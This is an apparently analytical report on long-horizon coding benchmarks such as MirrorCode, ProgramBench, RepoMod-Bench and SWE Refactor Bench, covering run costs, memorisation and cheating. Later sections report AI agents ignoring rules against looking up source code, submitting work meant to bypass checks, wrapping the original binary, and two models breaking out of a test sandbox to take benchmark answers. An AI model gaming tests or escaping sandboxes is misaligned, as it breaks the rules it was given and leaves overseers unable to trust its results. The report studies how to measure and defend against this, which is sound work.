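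Companies that sell access to models charge separately for input, the text a model reads, and output, the text it writes, including its reasoning. Output costs several times as much per token as input. Input the model has recently read is much cheaper than new input, because the company temporarily stores its earlier calculations in a cache and doesn't have to repeat them. In October 2026, Amplifying listed OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at $2 per million tokens of new input, $0.10 for cached input and $10 for output.

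The cache expires after a while, so if an agent waits a long time for a test to finish, its next step may cost many times as much as usual.

### The bill for a billion tokens

One of MirrorCode's developers put the cost of Opus 4.6's unfinished billion-token run on Pkl at $550, or $0.55 per million tokens. Kilo, a company that sells a coding agent, lists Opus 4.6 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At those prices, a billion tokens would cost $5,000 if all were new input and $25,000 if all were output.

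Anthropic's discount for cached input was 90%, which brings the price down to $0.50 per million. A billion cached tokens would therefore cost $500, only slightly less than the actual bill. The following split would produce that bill, ignoring a small surcharge for storing text in the cache:

| Type of token | Millions of tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 995.5 | $0.50 | $498 |
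| New input | 3 | $5 | $15 |
| Output | 1.5 | $25 | $38 |
| Total | 1,000 | $0.55 on average | about $550 |

The real split may differ a little, but about 99% of the tokens must have been cached input. Even if all the spending above the cached rate had gone to output, the agent could have written only about 2 million tokens.

At roughly 10 tokens per line, the 61,000 lines of the original Pkl come to about 600,000 tokens. With a budget of a billion tokens, the agent could write only a little over three times that much, and this had to cover its reasoning, commands and corrections as well as the program.

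The scaffold's settings also affect how many steps the budget allows. If compaction kept the context half as long on average, the same billion tokens would cover about twice as many steps, but the agent would lose details more often.

### Costs and running times

The known costs cover a wide range:

| Run | Cost | Running time | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench, Opus 4.7 (average per program) | $3.81 | 6 hours at most | – |
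| gotree, Opus 4.7 | $251 | 14 hours | $18 |
| Pkl, Opus 4.6 | $550 | – | – |
| One of the largest MirrorCode tasks | $2,600 | 19 days | $6 |

Rebuilding gotree cost $100–400 for the versions that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote in several languages, according to the June release, which Clark quotes.

The 19-day run lasted 33 times as long as the gotree run but cost only 10 times as much. Epoch AI doesn't say on its MirrorCode page which model it used, so a cheaper or slower model may be part of the reason. Agents also wait for code to compile and tests to finish, which adds hours without adding tokens, so the length of a run is a poor guide to how much work the model did.

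### Too little ability or too little budget

When a run ends at its token limit, the result doesn't show whether the model was unable to rebuild the program or just needed more tokens. According to the April announcement, which the newsletter Axis of Ordinary reproduced in *Links for 2026-04-12* (2026), agents were still making progress on the harder tasks when they reached their limits. The announcement called it plausible that Opus 4.6 would rebuild Pkl with a higher budget. On Epoch AI's podcast, Adamczewski made the same guess about programs of up to about 100,000 lines, but said he was very uncertain.

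An agent can keep improving without ever passing every test. Suppose that after a billion tokens its program still fails 64 tests and so scores zero. If each further billion tokens removes eight failures, the program will pass every test after 9 billion. If instead the failures halve each time the total number of tokens doubles, the program will still fail about six tests after 10 billion tokens and one after 64 billion.

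Progress can also stop. On the podcast, Adamczewski discussed an experiment in which Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had AI agents write a C compiler, at a cost of up to $20,000. Adamczewski thought Carlini ended it when the work seemed to stagnate and attempts to make the compiler's output faster were introducing bugs, but he wasn't sure. Carlini might also have reached the amount he wanted to spend, he said.

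Opus 4.7's later success with Pkl doesn't show what a larger budget would have done for Opus 4.6. If Pkl is a Medium program, both models had the same limit of a billion tokens, so the improvement came from the newer model or from chance. If Pkl is Large, both the model and the budget changed, and the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

Running the same model on the same program with several budgets would separate them. It would also help to know how many tests the program passed after each hundred million tokens, and whether the agent submitted its work or ran out of tokens. An agent that submits a faulty program with most of its budget left, as agents usually did in ProgramBench, wouldn't benefit from a higher limit unless something made it continue. The April result for Pkl supports the claim that Opus 4.6 didn't rebuild it with a billion tokens, but not that it couldn't.

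On shorter tasks, spending more has brought small gains. Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* describes a test by the technology outlet VentureBeat, in which models repaired faults planted in a real project of about 8,400 lines. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 9 of 15 attempts for $29 with a limit of 70 tool calls per attempt, and in 10 for about $33 with a limit of 100, a difference that could easily be luck.

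A Snorkel AI leaderboard compares GPT-6 Astra at two reasoning settings on a test with 196 checkpoints. The extra-high setting cost $3.87 per checkpoint, almost three times the $1.33 for medium. By the strictest measure, the model solved 32 checkpoints at extra-high and 29 at medium. The two runs also used different versions of the scaffold. Neither run was long enough to show what happens between one billion and ten billion tokens.

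### Ten billion tokens in seven days

At the Pkl run's price of $0.55 per million tokens, the leaderboard's budget of 10 billion tokens would cost $5,500, but an agent may not have time to use it all. At the same price, the gotree run would have used about 460 million tokens in 14 hours, a pace of 5.5 billion in seven days. The 19-day run would have used 4.7 billion in total, or about 1.7 billion a week on average. These estimates are rough because prices differ between models, but at either pace the agent would run out of time well before it ran out of tokens.

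The increase from one billion tokens to ten may therefore help less than it seems to.

A time limit also makes the score depend on how quickly the company's servers produce text. If the servers are slow during the week of the test, the same model gets less done. Token limits avoid this problem, but the same number of tokens can cost far more with some models than with others. At GPT-6.1 Sol's October prices, the mix of tokens in the table above would cost about $120 instead of $550, provided the context stayed below 272,000 tokens, where higher rates begin. Giving every model the same amount of money would be closer to how a customer chooses, but scores could then change whenever a company changed its prices.

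A one-week limit is practical for a leaderboard because Epoch AI can have a new model's results within about a week if it does all the runs at the same time.

### The price of a leaderboard entry

The total cost of a model's 90 leaderboard runs depends heavily on what an average run costs:

| Assumed cost of each run | Cost of 90 runs |
|---|---|
| $251, as for gotree | about $23,000 |
| $958, seven nineteenths of the cost of the 19-day run | about $86,000 |
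| $2,600, the full cost of that run | $234,000 |
| $5,500, for 10 billion tokens at the Pkl price | $495,000 |

These totals are illustrations, not Epoch AI's spending. Epoch AI's MirrorCode page doesn't give the total cost of the runs or the size of METR's grant. The cost of an entry probably varies a lot between models. A cheap model that stops early may cost less than the first line of the table. The last line assumes that every run uses its whole budget, which the time limit makes unlikely.

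A full set of ProgramBench runs with Opus 4.7 cost about $762 (200 × $3.81). Shorter tasks cost less. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular framework for building websites, paid $75 for all 63 runs of its own coding benchmark with Claude Fable 5.1.

Like MirrorCode, a security benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University can be expensive to run. The Decoder reports in *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* that 122 attempts by Claude Mythos Preview cost about $36,428, or $299 each, while 123 attempts by GPT-5.5 cost roughly $3,075, or $25 each.

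### Whether newer models cost less

Among the models tested on MirrorCode in June, GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as the older GPT-5 for the same tasks, while Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as the older Opus 4.1, according to The Decoder.

Anthropic's list prices may explain most of the fall in cost. Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, three times the prices of Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.7 kept the lower prices, it used about as many tokens as Opus 4.1 and solved more programs. GPT-5.5's higher cost could come from higher prices, longer runs or both. Longer runs aren't necessarily wasteful, since a model that stops before finishing the program costs less but fails the task.

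For later models, the available comparisons come from shorter tasks. On Senior SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, Snorkel AI (2026) reports these average output costs:

| Model | Reasoning setting | Average output cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | extra-high | $0.53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | extra-high | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | maximum | $3.43 |
| Claude Opus 5 | high | $1.80 |
| Claude Fable 5 | high | $2.98 |

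Again the newer OpenAI model costs more than its predecessor and the newer Opus costs less, although Opus 5 ran at a lower setting. These figures exclude the cost of input, which accounted for most of the cost of the Pkl run, so they can't be used to predict the cost of a long run. On the Ruby on Rails benchmark, where the figures cover the full cost, Fable 5.1 cost about half as much as Fable 5 ($75 against $146) and solved the task in one more run.

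The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance is falling much faster. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that it has dropped by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. At that rate, a $251 gotree run would cost about $19 a year later. But Roodman's five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, and long programming tasks may not follow the same trend. Testing the best model available also often remains expensive, because the newest models are larger and reason for longer.

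### Comparison with an engineer's pay

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median wage of software developers at $133,080 a year in May 2024, or about $64 an hour. METR used a much higher figure of $150 an hour in another study, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports. The estimate for gotree is 2–17 weeks of human work, which gives the following comparison with the $251 run:

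| Hourly rate | Pay for 2 weeks | Pay for 17 weeks | $251 as a share of that pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $64 (US median wage) | $5,100 | $43,500 | 4.9% to 0.6% |
| $150 (METR's assumption) | $12,000 | $102,000 | 2.1% to 0.2% |

The run was therefore between 20 and 400 times cheaper than the engineer. Most of that uncertainty comes from the estimate of human time. Redwood Research estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have become longer. The gotree figures are broadly consistent with this estimate.

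The comparison leaves out failed runs, which also cost money. If only one run in ten succeeded, each success would cost $2,510 on average, still about half the median pay for two weeks. MirrorCode's tests make failures easy to recognise. On a project without such tests, someone would have to inspect every attempt, and paying that person could soon cost more than the runs.

It also leaves out the work of preparing the task. Adamczewski said on the podcast that two more engineers would have sped up MirrorCode's development, which involved adding target programs and setting up the infrastructure. A company that wanted a program rebuilt would have to prepare its own tests. Those tests would also help a human engineer, so not all of the money spent on them should be counted as a cost of using the AI.

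The comparison also leaves out employee benefits, office costs, the time needed to hire someone, and the value of having the program after 14 hours instead of several weeks, all of which would favour the agent. But gotree is already free to download, so nobody saved thousands of dollars by having a model rebuild it. A rebuild would save money only if somebody needed the program and couldn't get it more cheaply.

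AI has a much smaller cost advantage when nobody can specify the result in advance. METR (2026) proposes measuring an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people are better value than AI agents. Its example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Each 1% improvement in speed takes people about 16 hours, or very roughly $2,500 at METR's hourly rate. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run on the same problem, and The Decoder reports estimated expenditure horizons of $0 to $3,300 for them.

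In the speedrun, the agent has to find an idea that may not exist, and people also spent most of their time on ideas that failed. In MirrorCode, each failing test shows the agent where its program is wrong. This contrast probably explains much of the difference, so the gotree ratio shouldn't be applied to research or open-ended engineering.

Spending also matters for claims about progress. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that if the cost of AI runs grows faster than the length of the tasks they complete, AI becomes less competitive with people even as time horizons rise. Part of the trend in time horizons would then come from larger budgets. For example, if models completed tasks three times as long each year but the runs cost six times as much, their cost relative to a person's would double each year. Redwood Research's estimate suggests that this hasn't happened so far. Checking this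 for MirrorCode would require the cost of every solved run as well as the solve rates.

### Who can pay for enough runs

Comparing ten models at $23,000 to $234,000 each would cost between $230,000 and $2.3 million. AI companies can run their own models without paying list prices, but independent groups need grants or free access. The Carnegie Mellon researchers received credits from Anthropic and OpenAI and say they did their analysis independently. Still, a group that relies on such credits can test only what the companies are willing to support.

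Adamczewski expects benchmarks to keep getting more expensive and thinks this is acceptable as long as people care enough about the answers. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, suggested on the same podcast that it would be reasonable to measure benchmarking budgets as a percentage of AI companies' revenue.

Checking a single result is much cheaper. A university group could repeat the gotree run for a few hundred dollars, using the published scaffold and target programs.

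High costs also limit how often researchers can repeat each task. If a model's chance of solving a task is p, its chance of failing three independent runs is (1 − p)³. A model that solves the task half the time will fail all three runs 12.5% of the time, and one that solves it 63% of the time will still fail all three about 5% of the time. Three failures are therefore weak evidence that a task is beyond a model, and a single failure is even weaker evidence.

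The score also depends on how researchers combine repeated runs. For Senior SWE-bench, Snorkel AI reports how often a model solves a task in one run, in at least one of three, and in all three. A model with a 50% chance of solving each task on any run would score 50%, 87.5% and 12.5% on these measures. The second measure suits someone who can test each version and keep the best, while the third suits someone who needs the model to succeed every time. MirrorCode's leaderboard reports the success rate of single runs.

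It takes 29 failures in a row to show, at the usual 5% threshold, that a model solves a task less than 10% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). For gotree, 29 runs would cost about $7,300. For the task that took 19 days, they would cost $75,400, and all 29 would have to run at the same time to finish within three weeks.

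## Whether a pass could come from memory or cheating

A rebuilt program that passes every test is evidence of engineering ability only if the agent worked out the target program's behaviour and wrote the code itself. But the target programs are open source, so the model may have reproduced code it learned in training. The agent may also have cheated, for example by obtaining the original code or the expected answers during the run.

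### Code, design and public standards

Epoch AI accepts that models have probably seen the original code of MirrorCode's programs in training, which may inflate their scores. The code of the calendar utility `cal`, for example, has been public for decades. How much this contamination matters depends on what a model remembers.

A model might pass by reproducing the code of `cal` line by line from memory. That would not be evidence that it could rebuild a program it had never seen.

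A model might instead remember only the design. Some versions of `cal`, for example, contain a table of the days in September 1752. A model that recalls this idea saves some thought, but it still has to write the code and match the output. An engineer who had once read the source code would have the same advantage.

The model will almost certainly know the public facts behind the program, such as the leap-year rules and the date when Britain changed its calendar, which an engineer would look up. Some of the larger programs depend on similar knowledge. For example, gotree reads trees in the published Newick format, and mailauth follows published email standards. Knowing these standards also helps with unpublished programs that use them, so it doesn't make a pass misleading. But it wouldn't help with a company's private file format, and a model might do worse on a program built around one.

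Language models memorise text mainly when it appears many times in their training data. Many operating systems include a copy of `cal`, while gotree serves a specialised field and probably appears in far fewer places. Models are therefore most likely to recite the small Unix utilities, and the leaderboard leaves out the Small programs.

Length also affects how likely a model is to reproduce code from memory. OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes in SWE-bench Verified, but a fix is often only a few lines long. A model probably couldn't reproduce all 61,000 lines of Pkl correctly, but the agent could use a half-remembered version as a first draft and correct it with the help of the visible tests.

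### What the memorisation screen found

Researchers usually screen for memorisation by giving a model the start of a text and checking how closely its continuation matches the original. Epoch AI screened MirrorCode's target programs and found that models rebuilt several that passed the screen and failed to rebuild some that showed signs of memorisation. Epoch AI concludes that "the results were not dominated by memorization", but it can't rule out that memory helped.

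The successes show that a model can rebuild a program without being able to recite it. The model may still remember how the program works, even if it can't continue a file word for word.

The failures show that remembering some of the code isn't enough to rebuild a program. But widely copied and discussed programs tend to be large, so the memorised programs may have been harder to rebuild. If memory raised a model's chance of rebuilding such a program from 5% to 20%, the model would still usually fail.

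To measure how much memory helps, Epoch AI would have to compare solve rates for memorised and unmemorised programs of similar difficulty, and 25 programs are too few for that. Suppose 12 had passed the screen and 13 had not. Models solved 17 of the 25 (68%) at least once. If memory made no difference, the gap between the two groups would still have a standard error of:

√(0.68 × 0.32 × (1/12 + 1/13)) ≈ 0.19, or about 19 percentage points

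A real advantage of 20 points would be hard to distinguish from luck.

ProgramBench adds to the evidence that seeing a program's code in training isn't enough to rebuild it. Models did badly on FFmpeg and PHP, whose source code has been public for more than 20 years. Even where models did well, their programs were typically much shorter than the originals and split into far fewer files, so they don't look like code recited from memory.

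The best versions of gotree all fail the same one test, which suggests that the agents worked from what they could observe. An agent that had copied the original code, from memory or from a file, would probably have copied the tested behaviour too. A faulty test or an imperfect memory could also explain the failure.

Vetto argues more generally that seeing a program's code doesn't enable a model to reproduce it from the program's behaviour. It compares the task to the "reversal curse", the finding that models that learn a fact in one direction often can't use it in the other. For instance, a model may know the name of an actor's mother but be unable to name the actor when given the mother's name. The analogy is only partly convincing, because public code usually comes with a manual that describes what the program does, so models have seen the two together. Vetto also has an interest in promoting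 such tasks for training, which gives it a reason to play down contamination.

### Private and unpublished programs

Epoch AI's three private programs keep worked solutions out of later models' training data, but the original source code may have been online for years.

Two of the private programs are on the leaderboard, where they account for 12 of each model's 90 runs. If a model solved both, those passes could not have come from published MirrorCode solutions. Failing both would not show that its other passes did, because the two programs might just be difficult.

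To rule out memory of the code, a benchmark would need a program that has never been public or was written after the model's training ended. Epoch AI expects the abilities MirrorCode measures to carry over to an unseen codebase. This is still a prediction, though the evidence so far makes it plausible.

An easier test would be to alter some of the target programs. A researcher could change a few rules and output formats in gotree, build a new reference binary, and update the manual and tests. An agent that relied on its memory of the original would tend to get the changed features wrong. If models scored about the same on the altered programs as on the originals, memory of the code could not be contributing much.

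### Comparing Go with Ada

Changing the programming language makes recitation harder, since a Go program copied word for word won't work as Ada. In the June evaluation, agents had to rebuild every Small and Medium program in six languages, and normally only one of these could be the language of the original. If the programs had equal weight, reciting original code could have given a model at most about 17 percentage points on them (one-sixth of 100), while Opus 4.7 scored 56%.

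A model could have seen other implementations of some of these programs in training. Programmers have rewritten the standard Unix utilities in many languages, as exercises or as replacements. Ada versions are much rarer, so asking for a rebuild in Ada is a more useful test of whether the model can write the program without relying on memory.

Claude Fable 5 scores 64% and 61% on the leaderboard in the two languages, usually Go and Ada. A model that depended on reciting Go code would have done much worse in Ada. But if each score covers 39 runs (three for each of 13 programs), chance variation between runs gives the difference a standard error of up to 11 points, so one language could still have a real advantage of 20 points.

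Most of the comparison also has little to do with recited code, because many of the target programs were not written in Go. ruff is written in Rust and Pkl mainly in Java and Kotlin, so an agent writing in Go or Ada has to use a different language from the original. gotree is a better test of recitation, since the original is in Go and both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rebuilt it in several languages. Reciting the original can't explain the versions that aren't in Go.

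A model that has memorized the Go code well enough could translate it into Ada function by function, and its solve rates in the two languages would then be similar. The comparison is therefore evidence against recitation but not against detailed memory of a design. A lower score in Ada would not prove that memory had helped in Go either, because models are trained on so little Ada that they may just write it less well.

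### ProgramBench's forced change of language

ProgramBench normally lets agents choose which programming language to use, and in half of all runs they choose the original program's language. They do so most often for Go projects (70%) and less often for C or C++ (46%) and Rust (44%). Yang and colleagues ran the benchmark again, this time requiring agents to use a different language from the original. If models had been reciting code, their scores should have fallen.

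The scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 fell noticeably, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2% each, and the other models' scores hardly changed. The models mostly obeyed the rule, and the share of programs written in Python rose from 36% to 51%.

The models' usual preferences suggest an explanation that doesn't involve memory:

| Model | Share of programs in Python with a free choice | Effect of the forced change |
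|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | gained 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | little change |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | little change |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | noticeable drop |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14% | noticeable drop |

None of the original projects is mainly in Python, so the rule did not constrain agents that would have chosen Python anyway. It therefore had little effect on GPT-5.4 but forced the Opus models, which tend to use Rust and Go, to change language much more often.

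The Opus models may have lost access to code they remembered. They may also have lost the practical advantages of working in the original program's language. For instance, Go's standard library can generate a program's help text in a fixed layout. An agent rebuilding such a program in Go can get that layout automatically, while one using Python has to reproduce it by hand. Either loss would cause a drop, and the experiment can't separate the two.

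GPT-5.4's gain of 4.2% is also odd, because the rule could have changed its language in at most 21% of its runs. If the gain is in percentage points, those runs would have had to improve by 20 points on average (4.2 / 0.21) to produce it. Some of the gain probably came from chance or from the changed instructions. Yang and colleagues suggest that models don't reliably choose the language that suits them, so a forced change can happen to move them to a better one.

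The experiment shows that the models keep most of their performance when the language changes. It can't show how much they remember, and because they almost never rebuild a program completely in ProgramBench, the result applies to partial scores rather than passes.

### What agents did with internet access

Agents with internet access can look up the code instead of remembering it. Yang and colleagues tested this by giving four models unrestricted access but telling them not to look up the source code. Nine AI judges, three from each of three model families, then checked the record of every run for agents that had found the source code or submitted a program that merely passed its work to the reference binary. A run counted as cheating if at least five judges flagged it.

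The judges flagged 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT-5 mini. For the first three models, 79–95% of the violations involved looking up source code.

For those three models, the judges disagreed on 40–57% of tasks. This is less serious than it sounds, because even accurate judges would often disagree. If a disagreement means that at least one judge dissented, nine judges who were each right 95% of the time would disagree on 37% of tasks (1 − 0.95⁹), but their majority verdict would almost always be correct. This calculation assumes that the judges make mistakes independently, though, and some of the cases were hard for all of them.

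In one run, Sonnet 4.6 read the code of third-party packages already on the machine. Five judges called this cheating, and four disagreed because the packages weren't the target program. In another run, the model read the project's public technical documentation online. Four judges objected, one too few to flag the run. A human panel might well have split the same way, because the rules didn't clearly cover either case.

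Yang and colleagues therefore blocked internet access altogether instead of trying to police it. These rates don't apply to ProgramBench's published scores, which come from runs without internet access, or to MirrorCode's. But they show that some models will ignore an explicit rule when breaking it makes the task much easier, so instructions alone aren't enough to prevent cheating.

### Cheating on long tasks

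Long runs give an agent more time to find a shortcut. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checked 1,300 runs on 20 long software tasks for cheating, using an AI judge to rate each run for suspicious behaviour. In 13.8% of the runs, the agent took at least one step towards getting around the task, and in 10.2% it submitted work containing a clear attempt to bypass the checks. None of these 132 submissions received credit.

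The rate depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.5 submitted such work in 26% of its 200 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, while Opus 4.7 did so in one run (0.5%). The scaffold also mattered. In a smaller set of failed runs, cheating accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's failures in one scaffold and 24% in another. Attempts were most common on tasks that involved reconstructing existing software, as the tasks in MirrorCode and ProgramBench do.

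Desai and colleagues found no successful cheats, but they could count only attempts that left evidence in the record or set off one of their checks. If an agent cheated undetected and passed, its run would count as honest work. They say they haven't measured how many cases they missed, and they describe their rates as lower bounds.

METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how much cheating can distort a measurement. METR (2026), which defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids, detected a higher rate of it in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same type of scaffold. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, Sol's estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the attempts in which Sol cheated. METR considered none of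 these estimates reliable.

METR adds that the wording of the prompts can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, so the report is unlikely to exaggerate the problem.

A similar problem on MirrorCode would have a smaller but still noticeable effect. A model that cheated successfully on one leaderboard program in all six runs would gain 6.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5's scores are somewhat reassuring. The model cheated often in SWE-Marathon but scored only 10% on MirrorCode's leaderboard, so if it tried to cheat there, it seldom succeeded.

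Cutting off the internet is a strong but imperfect safeguard. Clark reports that in July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and took the answers to a security benchmark from the company Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced those models' usual refusals to attack computer systems, and it attributed their behaviour to an extreme focus on the test. Nothing suggests that a model has done this in a MirrorCode run, but an agent that escaped would find the source code of most target programs within minutes.

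### Who has checked MirrorCode's defences

MirrorCode's main defences are its held-out tests and its separate scoring sandbox. Epoch AI tested these defences by instructing agents to cheat to get a high score, and reports that "no agent successfully cheated using our current scaffold".

This is a better test than waiting for agents to cheat on their own, because it shows what they can do when they try. How much it rules out depends on the number of attempts. If none of 10 attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With 100 failed attempts, that upper limit falls to 3%. The claim also covers only the agents that Epoch AI used and one version of the scaffold. Epoch AI keeps adding new models to its leaderboard, and a stronger model may find a weakness that earlier ones missed.

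METR can't serve as an outside checker because it funded MirrorCode and helped develop it. No independent group appears to have published a repeat of the cheating test. Desai and colleagues compare their own benchmark with MirrorCode, which they say has no measures to prevent or detect cheating and no adversarial review. But they cite the preliminary announcement from April, and their assessment doesn't match the safeguards that Epoch AI now describes. They also name MirrorCode among the benchmarks whose developers had documented cheating during runs, which is a good reason to want an outside check.

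Other groups could check whether passes come from memory or cheating, since the scaffold and 22 of the programs are public. They could tell the newest models to cheat on some of the Small programs, where runs should cost relatively little. They could also read the programs that passed. Plagiarism-detection software can compare a rebuilt program with the original source code, and long identical passages would suggest recitation or a leak. This comparison works best when both programs are in the same language, so the Go versions of gotree would be a good place to start.

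## Rebuilding from source code or from written requirements

In MirrorCode and ProgramBench, agents learn what a program does by running it. Other benchmarks from 2026 give the agent source code to translate, or a written description of software to build from scratch. Comparing these benchmarks helps separate the difficulty of discovering a program's behaviour from the difficulty of writing the code.

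### What each kind of input changes

The `cal` program, for example, treats 1700 as a leap year. An agent with only the reference binary has to think of running `cal 2 1700` to find this out. An agent with the source code can read the rule, provided it opens the right file and notices. An agent with a written description should find the rule stated there, but if the writer left it out, the agent has no program to try and may never learn it.

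| The agent receives | How it learns the behaviour | How it designs the new program | What it can check its work against |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program it can only run | trying inputs | from nothing | the original program |
| The source code | reading code | can follow the original's structure | the original program, if it can build it |
| A written description | reading text | from nothing | its own tests |

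Source code gives the agent the most information. In RepoMod-Bench, the sandbox also contains the tools for building the original program, so the agent can run it as well as read it. But the agent has to read a large codebase and handle differences between the original language and the new one.

With a written description, the AI doesn't have to work out what a program does by probing it. Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) argue in *E2E-SWE* that finding out everything a program must do can be harder than writing the code, so a low score on MirrorCode or ProgramBench may reflect poor probing rather than poor programming. Descriptions also suit code libraries, which have no commands to run, but someone has to write them without leaving anything out.

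### RepoMod-Bench

Li and colleagues chose 21 projects in eight languages, ranging from a 14-line web service to qalculate, a calculator with 211,000 lines. They converted each project's own tests to a common format and dropped any that depended on the program's internals. Each original program had to pass all of its remaining tests, which totaled 11,616 across the projects.

The agent gets the source code, an empty folder and the name of the new language. It has four hours and can download packages, but it never sees the tests. Each project's score is the share of tests the translation passes.

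Li and colleagues ran two models in three scaffolds, once per project. The count of perfect translations below comes from their results for each project:

| Scaffold | Model | Average share of tests passed | Projects with every test passed | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.2% | 4 of 21 | 39 minutes |
| OpenCode | GPT-5.2 | 43.0% | 4 of 21 | 16 minutes |
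| OpenCode | Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.0% | 2 of 21 | 22 minutes |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.2 | 30.4% | 5 of 21 | 20 minutes |

Codex CLI has the lowest average score but the highest number of perfect translations, so it would rank first instead of last under MirrorCode's strict rule. With only one run per project, neither ranking is reliable.

The effect of size is much clearer. On average, the agents passed 91.3% of the tests on projects under 10,000 lines, 66.9% on projects between 10,000 and 50,000, and 15.3% on larger ones. No agent passed every test on a project with more than 19,300 lines. But scores can differ widely between projects of similar size. The query language jmespath and the web client httpie-xh both have about 19,000 lines. Every agent passed at least 99.8% of the tests on jmespath, while the scores on httpie-xh ranged from 0% to 96%.

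### Why having the source code didn't prevent the fall

On the large projects, the agents often translated only a small part of the program. Codex CLI wrote 773 lines for uncrustify, a 162,000-line code formatter. For the to-do list program taskwarrior, agents typically implemented 10 to 12 of the more than 52 commands. They also stopped with most of their four hours left, much as agents did in ProgramBench.

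Agents can open any file when they need it, so Li and colleagues think the main difficulty is keeping a coherent picture of thousands of connected files. They may be right, but the agent can't have seriously attempted most of uncrustify in only 773 lines, so this result barely tested its understanding of the whole program.

Other translations were nearly complete but failed because of one mistake. In OpenCode with Claude's version of tokei, a tool that counts lines of code, the counts were off by one, and 96% of the tests failed. The same agent's version of charcoal-cli had a syntax error and wouldn't start. The agent could have caught both mistakes by comparing a few outputs with those of the original programs.

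Some failures come from the change of programming language. gitleaks, which searches code for leaked passwords, relies on text patterns that Go and Rust interpret slightly differently. The two agents using GPT-5.2 passed less than 6% of its tests, but the two using Claude passed more than 91%, so the problem was avoidable.

Li and colleagues attribute the failures on qalculate to a lack of knowledge of symbolic mathematics. This explanation is less convincing because the source code contains the methods the agent needed. Translating that much specialised code into another language is still hard, but it is a different problem from not knowing the mathematics.

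Agents without source code also score lower on larger programs. *Large-scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (2026) tested 13 models on building codebases from scratch. The average score, on a scale with its own normalisation, fell from 0.393 for projects with about 6 modules to 0.038 for those with about 119. The best result in the largest group was 0.129. Large programs therefore seem to be hard mainly because an agent has to write, connect and check so much code, and having the original to read helps with only part of that work.

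### Newer results from whole-project migrations

Source code also makes cheating easier. In an early trial with ten projects, before Li and colleagues forbade shortcuts, Codex CLI passed 99.5% of the tests but translated only three of the projects. It wrote wrappers that ran the original program for five others, and used an external library or copied an existing project for the remaining two.

Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Refactor Bench*, designed their scoring around this problem. Agents must move 20 working projects to a new language, framework, platform or build system, with 6 to 30 hours for each and no internet access. The scoring has three stages:

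1. An AI judge reads both codebases and rejects the work if the old technology is still there.
2. The new version must pass every one of a fixed set of checks, about 6,500 per project on average.
3. Six AI agents spend up to an hour each looking for a case where the two versions behave differently.

A submission that passes the first two stages earns 40 points, plus 10 for each of the six agents that finds no problems. Two software engineering researchers independently judged 156 runs and agreed with the AI judge on 90% of them. When they disagreed, the AI judge was usually stricter.

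In August, Claude Opus 5 had the best average score, 47.0 out of 100, at about $75 per task. The seven language rewrites are the closest match to RepoMod-Bench:

| Runs that | All 20 projects | The 7 language rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| started | 520 | 182 |
| really migrated the project | 340 | 100 |
| also passed every fixed check | 88 | 12 |
| also survived all six agents | 28 | 4 |

The projects for the language rewrites have between 4,400 and 39,800 lines, so agents with the source code still fail on programs of moderate size. Unlike the agents in RepoMod-Bench, these newer agents with longer time limits seem to translate most of the program and then get small details wrong. Opus 5 passed about 92% of the fixed checks on average across all the projects. Of the 340 runs that actually migrated a project, 58% passed at least 99% of the checks, but only 26% passed them all, and 18 runs failed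 exactly one.

Five runs on cmark, a C program that implements CommonMark, passed every check but did not count as successes, though they would have under MirrorCode. The judge found that the new Rust code followed the C code statement by statement, without the memory safety that is the usual reason for moving to Rust.

### E2E-SWE and the quality of the description

Ding and colleagues at Meta published E2E-SWE on 1 October 2026. It has 186 tasks in 11 languages, based on real projects with a median of 7,360 lines. For each task, a software engineer working with a language model first wrote new tests, then a description that covers every behaviour the tests check. The median description is about 17,000 characters long, and the median number of tests per task is 38.

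The agent works offline for up to four hours and never sees the tests. It must pass all of them to solve the task. Ding and colleagues ran 13 models four times each in a simple scaffold. They also ran the models once on the older NL2Repo-Bench, which asks for Python projects from a written description but uses the original projects' own tests. These are some of the solve rates:

| Model | E2E-SWE | NL2Repo-Bench |
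|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 22.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.1% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.6% | 8.7% |
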